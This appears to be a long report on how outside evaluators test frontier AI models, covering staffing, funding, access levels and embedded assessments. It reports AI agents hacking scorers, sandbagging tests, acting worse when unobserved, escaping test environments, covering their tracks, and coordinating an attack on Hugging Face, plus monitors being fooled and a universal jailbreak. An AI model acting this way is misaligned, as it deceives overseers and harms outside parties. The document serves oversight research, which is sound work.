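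Across all the revisions that Zhu traced, 75% of the important changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. By the stricter standard, developers left 70% of these changes undisclosed, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Google DeepMind once set a threshold at AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 pace. The new version dropped the number and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

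Zhu used Anthropic's Claude for the first round of coding and for the checks on it, and no second person coded the changes independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. Counting by section instead of by commitment also changes the 64% to 49%. But Zhu published the texts and the coding, so anyone who doubts a particular change can look it up. That isn't always possible with the developers' own records. Anthropic published a list of changes to a separate compliance document and then withdrew the three earlier versions, so readers can't check the list.

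None of this establishes whether a company does what its framework promises. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of compliance remain limited, partly because little information is public and no standard external audit exists.

### Journalism

Reporters can sometimes find out what happened inside a company. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. Some testers of o3 had less than a week, while testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper also reported that developers commonly tested earlier checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, instead of the model they released. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and that its checkpoints were basically identical to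 the models it launched.

The reporting established that the tests had got shorter, since OpenAI didn't dispute it. To determine whether the shorter tests were good enough, an outsider would need to compare the checkpoints with the released model and see the test records, and the sources' testimony couldn't provide either.

Leaked documents are stronger evidence than testimony. In August 2025 Reuters obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which permitted "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called those passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked about them. The rules showed what behavior Meta's staff had approved, but not how often the chatbots behaved that way.

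Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. To judge that total, a reader needs to know what counts as an incident, how serious the typical one was and how heavily people were using the models. The companies hold most of that information.

Staff sources can also describe models that nobody outside has used. In November 2026, Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources saw a dangerous and growing gap between the power of AI and people's control over it. Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) repeated one researcher's warning that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that holding a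 model back from release while continuing to develop it "doesn't make it safe", and the worried employees seem to agree.

Two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one, but the two companies employ thousands of people, and worried employees have more reason to talk to a reporter. Readers can't question anonymous sources or examine the models they describe, and nobody can yet check a warning about future models.

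### What stays out of reach

Ordinary testers can't access unreleased models or those that a developer offers only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Training records are closed too, so an outsider can't rule out that a model was trained on the questions in a public test. Internal safeguards are just as hard to examine. The Future of Life Institute doesn't grade companies on what they spend to protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose it. It also has to assume that their official reports are truthful. A reporter may hear that a safeguard failed but can't inspect it or run it again.

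Even a sound test of a closed model can go out of date within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon noticed it flattering them and praising bad ideas. A test for flattery run the day before would have given a correct result for a version that ChatGPT's users no longer had. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later. Developers offer programmers dated versions of some models, which helps, but they can change the filters around a model without changing its date, and they eventually retire old versions. A government can also cut off access. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, which would have stopped any outside test that had just begun.

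## How many evaluators there are and how much they can test

Developers run most of the tests that their own system cards cite. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 run by anyone else, or a little over two per system card.

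The study finds that few third-party evaluators are visible and that the same ones recur from one developer to the next. Brundage and colleagues describe a few specialised private evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and the security company Irregular, and a few government agencies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also finds rigorous outside evaluation concentrated in "a handful of well-resourced organisations". It attributes this to a lack of specialised expertise, computing infrastructure and reproducible methods.

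In this count, an afternoon with a set of questions and a six-week investigation are each one evaluation. The count also leaves out undisclosed tests and the large amount of outside work that no system card cites. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 248 third-party sources on matters such as bias, privacy and environmental impact. It also examined 186 release reports from developers, which covered these subjects sparsely and often superficially. So the 68% describes the evidence that developers cite when they release a model. The outside share of all testing could be higher, or it could be lower if developers run many internal tests that they never publish.

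### Staff and money

METR is a leading evaluator, but it is small. In November 2026 its website listed 27 technical staff and six operations staff, in addition to its leaders and policy staff. Its tax return for 2024, which the newsroom ProPublica publishes in *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, shows income of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million, about half of it on pay.

METR's funding has grown since then. In late 2025, it told donors in its *Progress Report* (2025) that each of its three main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026. By August 2026, it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its *Updates*. That is nearly five times the roughly $15 million METR had said those lines of work could use in a year, though it isn't an annual budget, since donors often spread such commitments over several years.

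Government institutes started with very different amounts of funding. In 2023 the British government put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. For 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for the American institute that later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

OpenAI spent roughly $7 billion on computing in 2024, by an outside estimate, or about 850 times METR's total spending that year. METR would need far less than that to check OpenAI's work, because most of the money went on developing models and serving customers, which an evaluator doesn't have to do. But the gap means that a frontier developer can repeat an expensive experiment many times, while an outsider may have to choose which one to run.

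Large environmental groups are also richer. The Environmental Defense Fund's methane satellite alone cost about $88 million to build, more than METR raised in those six months.

An evaluator's income can also be erratic. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, reported revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The drop was probably less serious than it looks, because non-profits often record a grant covering several years in the year they receive it. Redwood kept working by drawing on its assets, but such uneven income makes it hard to promise someone a five-year job.

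### Where the time goes

Some useful checks take little labour. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. In October it reported a similar three-week test at OpenAI by two people, one from METR and one from Redwood Research. Both tests found new vulnerabilities. At Anthropic, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes.

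Three or six person-weeks were therefore enough to find flaws, but would not have been enough to establish that a system had no serious weaknesses. A developer that claims its monitoring is adequate needs to show the latter. A developer can also fix the flaws and replace the model within months, and then somebody has to repeat the work.

Broader assessments take more people. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies about how they used and monitored their agents. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation. It expected that conclusion to weaken within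 months as models improved, so METR needs to repeat the assessment regularly for it to stay useful.

METR's small staff was stretched across many projects in the autumn of 2026. Between 22 September and 20 November it published a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of an Anthropic risk report, the OpenAI monitoring test, an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and an update on models' research abilities. Its president also testified to the US Senate about AI agent incidents. Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees were working in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If all six are technical staff, more than a fifth of METR's technical team is working at one developer. On 16 November OpenAI signed its own assessment agreements with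 four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

Legal requirements are also increasing demand for auditors. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An audit of paperwork may need lawyers and accountants more than machine-learning researchers, but auditors who have to judge whether the safeguards work will compete for the same few specialists.

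Evaluators also have to protect what developers show them, and a group of METR's size has to pay for that security out of the same budget as its tests. In 2026 attackers stole a key METR used to access public models, and later systematically probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Short testing windows and computing costs

Developers largely decide how long a pre-release test can last. According to the *Financial Times*, some testers of OpenAI's o3 had less than a week. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, developers commonly gave outsiders the final checkpoint shortly before release.

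More money helps only a little with such a short deadline. An evaluator can run automated tests in parallel, but it can't recruit a virologist and complete a new laboratory study within a week. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks, not counting the planning. Testers who have a week mostly have to use what they have already built, and they may never properly follow up a strange result found on the fifth day.

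Computing costs depend on how thoroughly the evaluator tests a model. In the UK institute's hacking test, the model did much better when it could process more text, which costs more. METR reduces its own costs with what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers. Tokens are the units of text by which developers charge for using a model.

### Tests that models outgrow

Evaluators also have to keep replacing their tests, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they all do well on it. This can become expensive, as METR's best-known measure shows. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt them. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time.

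Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculations took people eight hours or less, and by late 2025 leading models could complete many of them. In January 2026 METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the uncertainty. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the plausible range fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, though METR still called its ranges "very wide".

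METR had measured how long people take on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. Measuring the other 26 would have taken 78 working days if three people had attempted each task and every attempt had lasted the minimum of eight hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives four months as the time horizon's doubling time. At that rate, an evaluator whose hardest useful task takes people eight hours would need a task of about 64 hours after a year, and each human attempt would take about eight working days.

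A set of tasks that can find the point where a model succeeds half the time may be useless for finding where it succeeds 99% of the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this would take many more tasks. A few broken tasks could also ruin the result. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a mistake in its instructions, a perfect model will appear to fail 1% of the time. This matters for safety claims because a developer that calls its agents reliable is usually claiming a success rate much higher than 50%.

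By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Their update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Open-ended tasks take expert time to score as well as to design, because a computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research plan is any good. Automatic scores also need checking. METR found that in some apparently successful runs on long tasks, the agent had hacked the test or otherwise cheated.

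### A small pool of people

Hiring may now be a bigger constraint than money, at least for METR. Barnes, METR's founder, says growing the team is its central constraint. METR wants people who follow the latest safety research closely enough to challenge a developer's arguments, and many of them could work for a developer instead. METR's best-paid technical employee earned about $244,000 in 2024, and METR has to compete with much richer companies whose pay has been rising fast.

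Some people do move from AI developers to evaluators. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that an Anthropic employee left for METR in 2026 and that an economist who had worked at OpenAI joined it in 2025. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community had always been small and close-knit, and that people from frontier developers were well suited to evaluating models. That is probably true, but these moves only redistribute existing specialists.

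Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team should mirror the development team role for role, because auditors can't check a role that none of them understands. This seems too strict for a narrow test, since the two people who broke OpenAI's monitoring didn't need a colleague who understood its training data. The standard is more reasonable for an audit of a whole company, but a few dozen people would struggle to meet it.

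### Taking part in a test and being able to run one

Counting participants can make capacity look larger than it is, because some of them can't run the test they are helping with. Adan and colleagues developed a framework called PAAI, for power, access, adequacy and independence, to separate the two:

- Power has two parts. Design authority is control over what evaluators test and how they score it. Infrastructure authority is control over the computers, data, funding and model access.
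- Access covers the terms on which an evaluator gets those resources, such as how long they last and whether it can renew them.
- Adequacy is whether the arrangement allows a rigorous test that also suits the place where people will use the system.
- Independence is whether the evaluator can choose its target, publish its findings and carry on testing without a provider's approval.

They applied it to twelve African projects from November 2022 to December 2025, selected from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers coded each project separately and then resolved their disagreements.

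| Arrangement | Who holds authority | Projects | Independence of African participants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders control the resources and all or part of the design | 4 | None or minimal in two; not assessed in two |
| Dependent innovation | Africans lead the design but don't control the resources for running tests | 5 | Partial in three; limited to critique or analysis in two |
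| Constrained independence | Africans lead the design and control at least some of the resources | 3 | High in two; partial in one |

The price of equipment explains less of this than one might expect. A Barcelona study of fetal ultrasound ran on a single consumer-grade graphics processor and used scans from hospitals in five African countries, but no African author had a role in its design or analysis. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan group, achieved high independence with about 20 hours of grant-funded processor time. A South African university team also achieved high independence, with no outside funding, although its reliance on volunteers limited the scale of its work. These last two projects were small studies of language technology, and their costs don't show what it would cost to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. None of the twelve projects documents access to a model before its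 release.

All twelve projects ran on time-limited resources, so a team could publish a good evaluation and then be unable to repeat it on the next model. One benchmark team, IrokoBench, got its computing from five short-term sources and had to apply for each separately.

Rich countries can be in a similar position. Adan and colleagues also classified the roles of the ten institutes in the international network across three joint testing exercises, held between November 2024 and July 2025. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysis. In the second exercise, Singapore ran all the tests in ten languages on its own platform, while Kenya annotated and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. In the third, Kenya built new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the reports, the lead institute ran them. Of the four non-lead institutes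 that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise, only Kenya didn't run models.

Like Kenya, Canada has no documented model runs, so national income can't fully explain which countries ran tests. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, and France, Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in the third. The published documents don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run models but couldn't, or chose other work.

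The framework is partly circular, as the paper acknowledges. It defines independence partly as the ability to run and repeat tests, so groups that control computers score higher. The more informative result is that no African team that led the design without also controlling the resources had more than partial independence. Twelve projects are too few for a statistical conclusion, but they do show that a list of participating countries is a poor measure of how many could check a developer's claim by themselves.

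### Whether capacity can grow quickly

The shortage might not last, because governments can fund institutes, consultancies can retrain staff, and AI systems can take over some of the work. METR has already raised money quickly, and it reports hiring excellent researchers and an experienced chief operating officer in the first half of 2026.

Governments have the best claim to be adding new testing capacity. The British institute has more technical staff than METR and doesn't have to persuade donors every year. But government and private capacity overlap. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, points out that the British and American institutes used test sets from outside groups, including METR, when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. METR also gives technical assistance to the EU AI Office and has released its testing platform, Hawk, which at least one government unit uses.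 Sharing lets an institute start work sooner, but institutes that use the same tasks can miss the same problems. Founders Pledge, which directs charitable donations, argues that the British, American and EU bodies have to rely on outside expertise "simply to fulfil their basic mandates". It funds work to fill that gap, so it has some reason to stress the need, but the institutes' use of borrowed tests supports its point.

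Consultancies have far more people. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI told Curi that many existing evaluations neglect things such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software. Booz Allen's work shows that there is a commercial market for testing, but it is weaker evidence that consultants could soon examine an unreleased model for deception or biological risk, because checking whether a product suits a client is a different job. Consultants might be more useful for the company-wide parts of an audit, such as security procedures and record-keeping, where they have relevant experience.

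AI tools are promising for the parts of an evaluation that a computer can check. METR found that agents could rebuild complex programs, work that would take people weeks, so they could presumably also write much of the software for a new test. They have done worse at the parts that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. That was in November 2026, and the next models may do better.

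Automatic scoring saves a lot of labour, but its reliability varies by language. In the third international exercise, AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute took part, and Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice such errors had the least control over the scoring tools. For now, an evaluator that uses AI to test in more languages still needs to find speakers of those languages to check the scores.

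## What access developers give to researchers and evaluators

Evaluators can only test what a developer lets them reach, however many staff they hire. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them about it, and how much time they get. Access may be good in one part and poor in another, for instance when an evaluator gets a deep look at a model for only four days.

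Grey-box access lies between black-box access (inputs and outputs only) and white-box access (all the internals). It gives evaluators a partial view of a model's internal workings, or lets them retrain the model on their own data. Developers can also share information about the model, from a list of safeguards to full records of the developer's own tests. Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, based on both the depth of access to the model and the information shared with it.

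| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit | Matching term in the EU Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of safeguards | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial, such as the developer's test methods and how well its filters perform | A big jump in capability | State of the art |
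| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports and controlled searches of the training data | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | More innovative |

The terms in the last column come from the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models and give those evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, but the Code doesn't spell out what any of these requires. Charnock and colleagues matched the terms to their levels themselves. On their reading, a signatory could sometimes satisfy the Code by giving evaluators black-box access and very little information.

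The Code is more specific about a developer's own testers. According to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), adequate access for these testers includes the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, its internals. Apollo wants outside evaluators to get access equivalent to whatever the developer's staff relied on, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it.

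The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and again with Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025. A week is rarely enough to design new tests, but a longer window may mean delaying the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during that time, in which case the evaluators spend four weeks on a version that nobody will use.

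### Credits, checkpoints and models without safeguards

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all run programmes that give researchers free credits to use their models. OpenAI's offered up to $1,000 in 2025. The credits pay for more queries to the same models that customers use, which helps a researcher show that a released model can do something or that it treats some users worse than others. But the researcher can't affect the decision to release the model, and can't easily tell whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it. Limits on the number of queries can also leave too few answers for a reliable statistical result.

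Access before release removes the first of these problems. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. The company wrote in a survey answer to the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors of o3 received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. Testers who have time to run a test on both can check whether an early result still holds for the launch candidate.

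For the second problem, evaluators need a version of the model without its safeguards. Besides switching off the filters, some developers share a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse. METR and SecureBio have both tested such versions. If a helpful-only model fails to explain a step in making a toxin, safety training isn't the reason, so the evaluator can conclude that the model probably lacks the ability, though someone who tried harder might still get the answer.

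That result doesn't measure how well the safeguards work, so evaluators also need access to the version with safeguards. When the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against the use of GPT-5.5 for hacking, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI adds that the testers had built custom software to reuse the method throughout long sessions. A safety claim that rests on safeguards needs both kinds of test to measure how much harm the model could do if the safeguards failed and how hard it is to make them fail.

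### Reasoning and internals

Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Customers often see only a summary of it, or nothing. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo the full chain of thought where they needed it, starting with GPT-5.

A record of how a model reached its answers can change how evaluators interpret its score. METR's first calculation for GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of about 13 hours. When people reviewed the runs, they found that the model had sometimes exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

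In Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the score looked fine but the model's reasoning raised a doubt. Apollo gave the model reason to believe that a high score might cause its developer to block its release or make it unlearn the skill. The model still got a perfect score on two versions of a question test. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend), compared with none of the control samples. Apollo could conclude that GPT-5.5 didn't sandbag in the test, but couldn't tell whether it would have done so if it had thought the threat was real.

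Models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour, so evaluators also want access to their internals. Even limited access can be useful. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but a product with millions of users would produce it regularly. If the developer shares the model's log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to choose each piece of text, the tester can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly.

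White-box methods look inside a model for signs of a belief or goal that it hasn't expressed. Anthropic used them on its model Mythos Preview. The model wrote in 0.8% of cases that it might be in a test, but in 6.5% its internals showed signs of the same suspicion when it hadn't written it down. An evaluator with only the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. These methods are still fairly new, and a pattern in a model's internals is harder to interpret than a sentence that states the suspicion.

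### Why a test of the finished model is no longer enough

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use, and it matters if the model behaves differently in the two. Apollo and OpenAI checked this for o3 by editing the model's reasoning partway through a task and letting it continue. When they removed passages in which o3 suspected a test, its rate of covert forbidden actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A standard test would therefore have made o3 look safer than it was, because it behaved worse when it wasn't thinking about being tested.

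Anthropic got a similar result with Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. When it suppressed the internal patterns linked to evaluation awareness, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Someone who can only send a model questions and read its answers cannot run either experiment. Apollo Research argues that outsiders should be able to suppress these patterns too. Apollo's business is evaluating models, so it would benefit from deeper access, but much of its evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

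Better access to the finished model would still not show evaluators what happened before its release, when the developer's staff may already be using it. Apollo Research argues that during that time a misaligned model could set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or interfere with the training of its successor. A test shortly before public release would come too late to prevent this. Whether the model succeeds depends partly on which AI agents the company monitors, what those agents are allowed to do, and who responds to an alarm.

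For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four developers let METR read their internal models' full reasoning. The report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents had broken out of test environments or tried to cover their tracks. METR learned far more than it could have from a final checkpoint, but it relied heavily on what the companies chose to share about internal events.

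### Work inside the company

An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat-packing plants. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues that evaluators on site can follow up an unexpected finding by asking the engineer responsible, and can examine systems that a developer would never connect to an outsider's computer.

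The first was METR's test of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026. The second followed a serious incident at OpenAI that summer.

#### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software through a known flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software store, which in effect became a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and roughly 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

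METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in unusual detail the access OpenAI gave to two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. OpenAI had planned for two days on site, between 29 and 31 July, but invited the team back twice in August, for six days in total. The team read about 1,300 transcripts with full reasoning, some of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They used AI models to help review the material, with an estimated $400,000 in free credits, 400 times the most that OpenAI's researcher programme offered in 2025.

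The extra visits made a difference. On the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. When the team pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a simpler and broader search. The team had also assumed that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing on the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

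The agents' reasoning also changed the account of why they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had reported that they did it to steal the answers to the test. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way, and they put days of work into defeating that check, which OpenAI had never implemented. An outsider could hardly have worked this out from records of the attack on Hugging Face's servers.

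But the access was narrow. The investigators could not query the unreleased model behind most of the transcripts. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just helped to hack another company, but it meant nobody could rerun the situation to see whether the model would do the same again, or something worse. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They had to ask for data and check it for gaps, partly by picking 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it.

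OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. These left out some of the most important matters:

- similar message boards, which agents had been using in training since May
- the agents' break-in to OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July
- how training had produced the behaviour
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would.

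According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, so the question about safeguards was an obvious one. Readers have to rely on OpenAI for the answer. The company published its own 37-page report on the same day, which according to Fortune (2026) covered events from before the attack to the days after it. METR hadn't seen that report before publication and had no remit to confirm it.

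Shortly before the investigation, METR had said that in a full inquiry into this kind of incident, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It had expected such an inquiry to take weeks or months. At OpenAI, investigators got most of the access to transcripts and staff that METR had described. They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about a tenth of the larger set of transcripts, but not the main model, and the training data was out of scope. METR still praised OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own investigation was under way, and OpenAI handed over more than it had originally planned.

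### The September pledges

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. The evaluators would check that the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support but made no specific commitments.

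Companies including Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This promise is much weaker, since a company could arguably keep it by sending a checkpoint to a testing firm, as several had already done.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes fairly close to Amodei's pledge. The six METR employees in Anthropic's offices have almost as much access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk-assessment staff, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's analysis, though it can redact non-public information. It also uses SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and has begun talks with others, including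 Hugging Face.

The pledge was for ongoing access, which can't be judged after less than two months. The arrangement also depends on Anthropic's continued consent. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers with a flat no, arguing in part that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges is right that this overstates the evaluators' authority, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Embedded evaluators can still be useful, because they can tell the public things it would not otherwise know, and a company that removed them would have to explain why.

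### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names two assessors besides Apollo Research and METR. They are Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire, a company that specialises in examining the models' internals.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What it can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers |
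| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking | A handful of models with their full reasoning, selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
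| Goodfire | Training runs, with the aim of monitoring and fixing them | Model internals |

This is far more access than outsiders normally get. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside the company. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and design its own experiments. Access to training records is directly relevant to how a model comes to misbehave, a question the Hugging Face investigators had to set aside.

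Transluce's access to OpenAI still falls short of the "employee level" access that Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the access as "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its staff have six weeks, starting in early December. They may ask for more access during that time, but OpenAI decides whether they get it and must approve each person Transluce sends. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than what Altman had pledged.

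Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord but not the pledge, and worries that the company is quietly backing away from the stronger commitment. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since the main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's own researchers. That work could well make the models safer, but it does less to help the public check OpenAI's claims.

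A more generous reading is that OpenAI is starting small. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. If that assessment gives Transluce the same access as an internal researcher, the November agreements will look like a reasonable first step.

Even so, the limits on scope matter now. METR's first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest training run. That is a sensible place to start, but this assessment wouldn't reveal a dangerous habit that developed in a smaller run or in the way staff use the finished model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends instead that evaluators get any relevant information they ask for unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse. It also recommends continuous assessment, whereas Transluce has six weeks.

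### Security and trade secrets

Developers have real reasons to be cautious about giving access. Someone with a helpful-only model could use it to plan a cyberattack. A record of which tricks defeat a safety filter would help criminals. Even log-probabilities can reveal trade secrets, since researchers have used them to work out details of a model's size and design. Evaluators are also a target for thieves, as the theft of METR's access key showed.

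Some of these risks have fairly standard remedies. A developer can let evaluators study a model's internals through a controlled connection, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can also vet evaluators beforehand, give them temporary accounts, log what they open and require them to work on company machines. On-site work may therefore be safer than remote work for the most sensitive material, although it also makes evaluators more likely to come across unrelated secrets.

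Cryptographic methods might eventually reduce the need for trust. For example, an evaluator could run a test in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer, without seeing the model's weights or revealing the test questions to the developer. Charnock and colleagues caution that such tools probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before developers can rely on them for large models.

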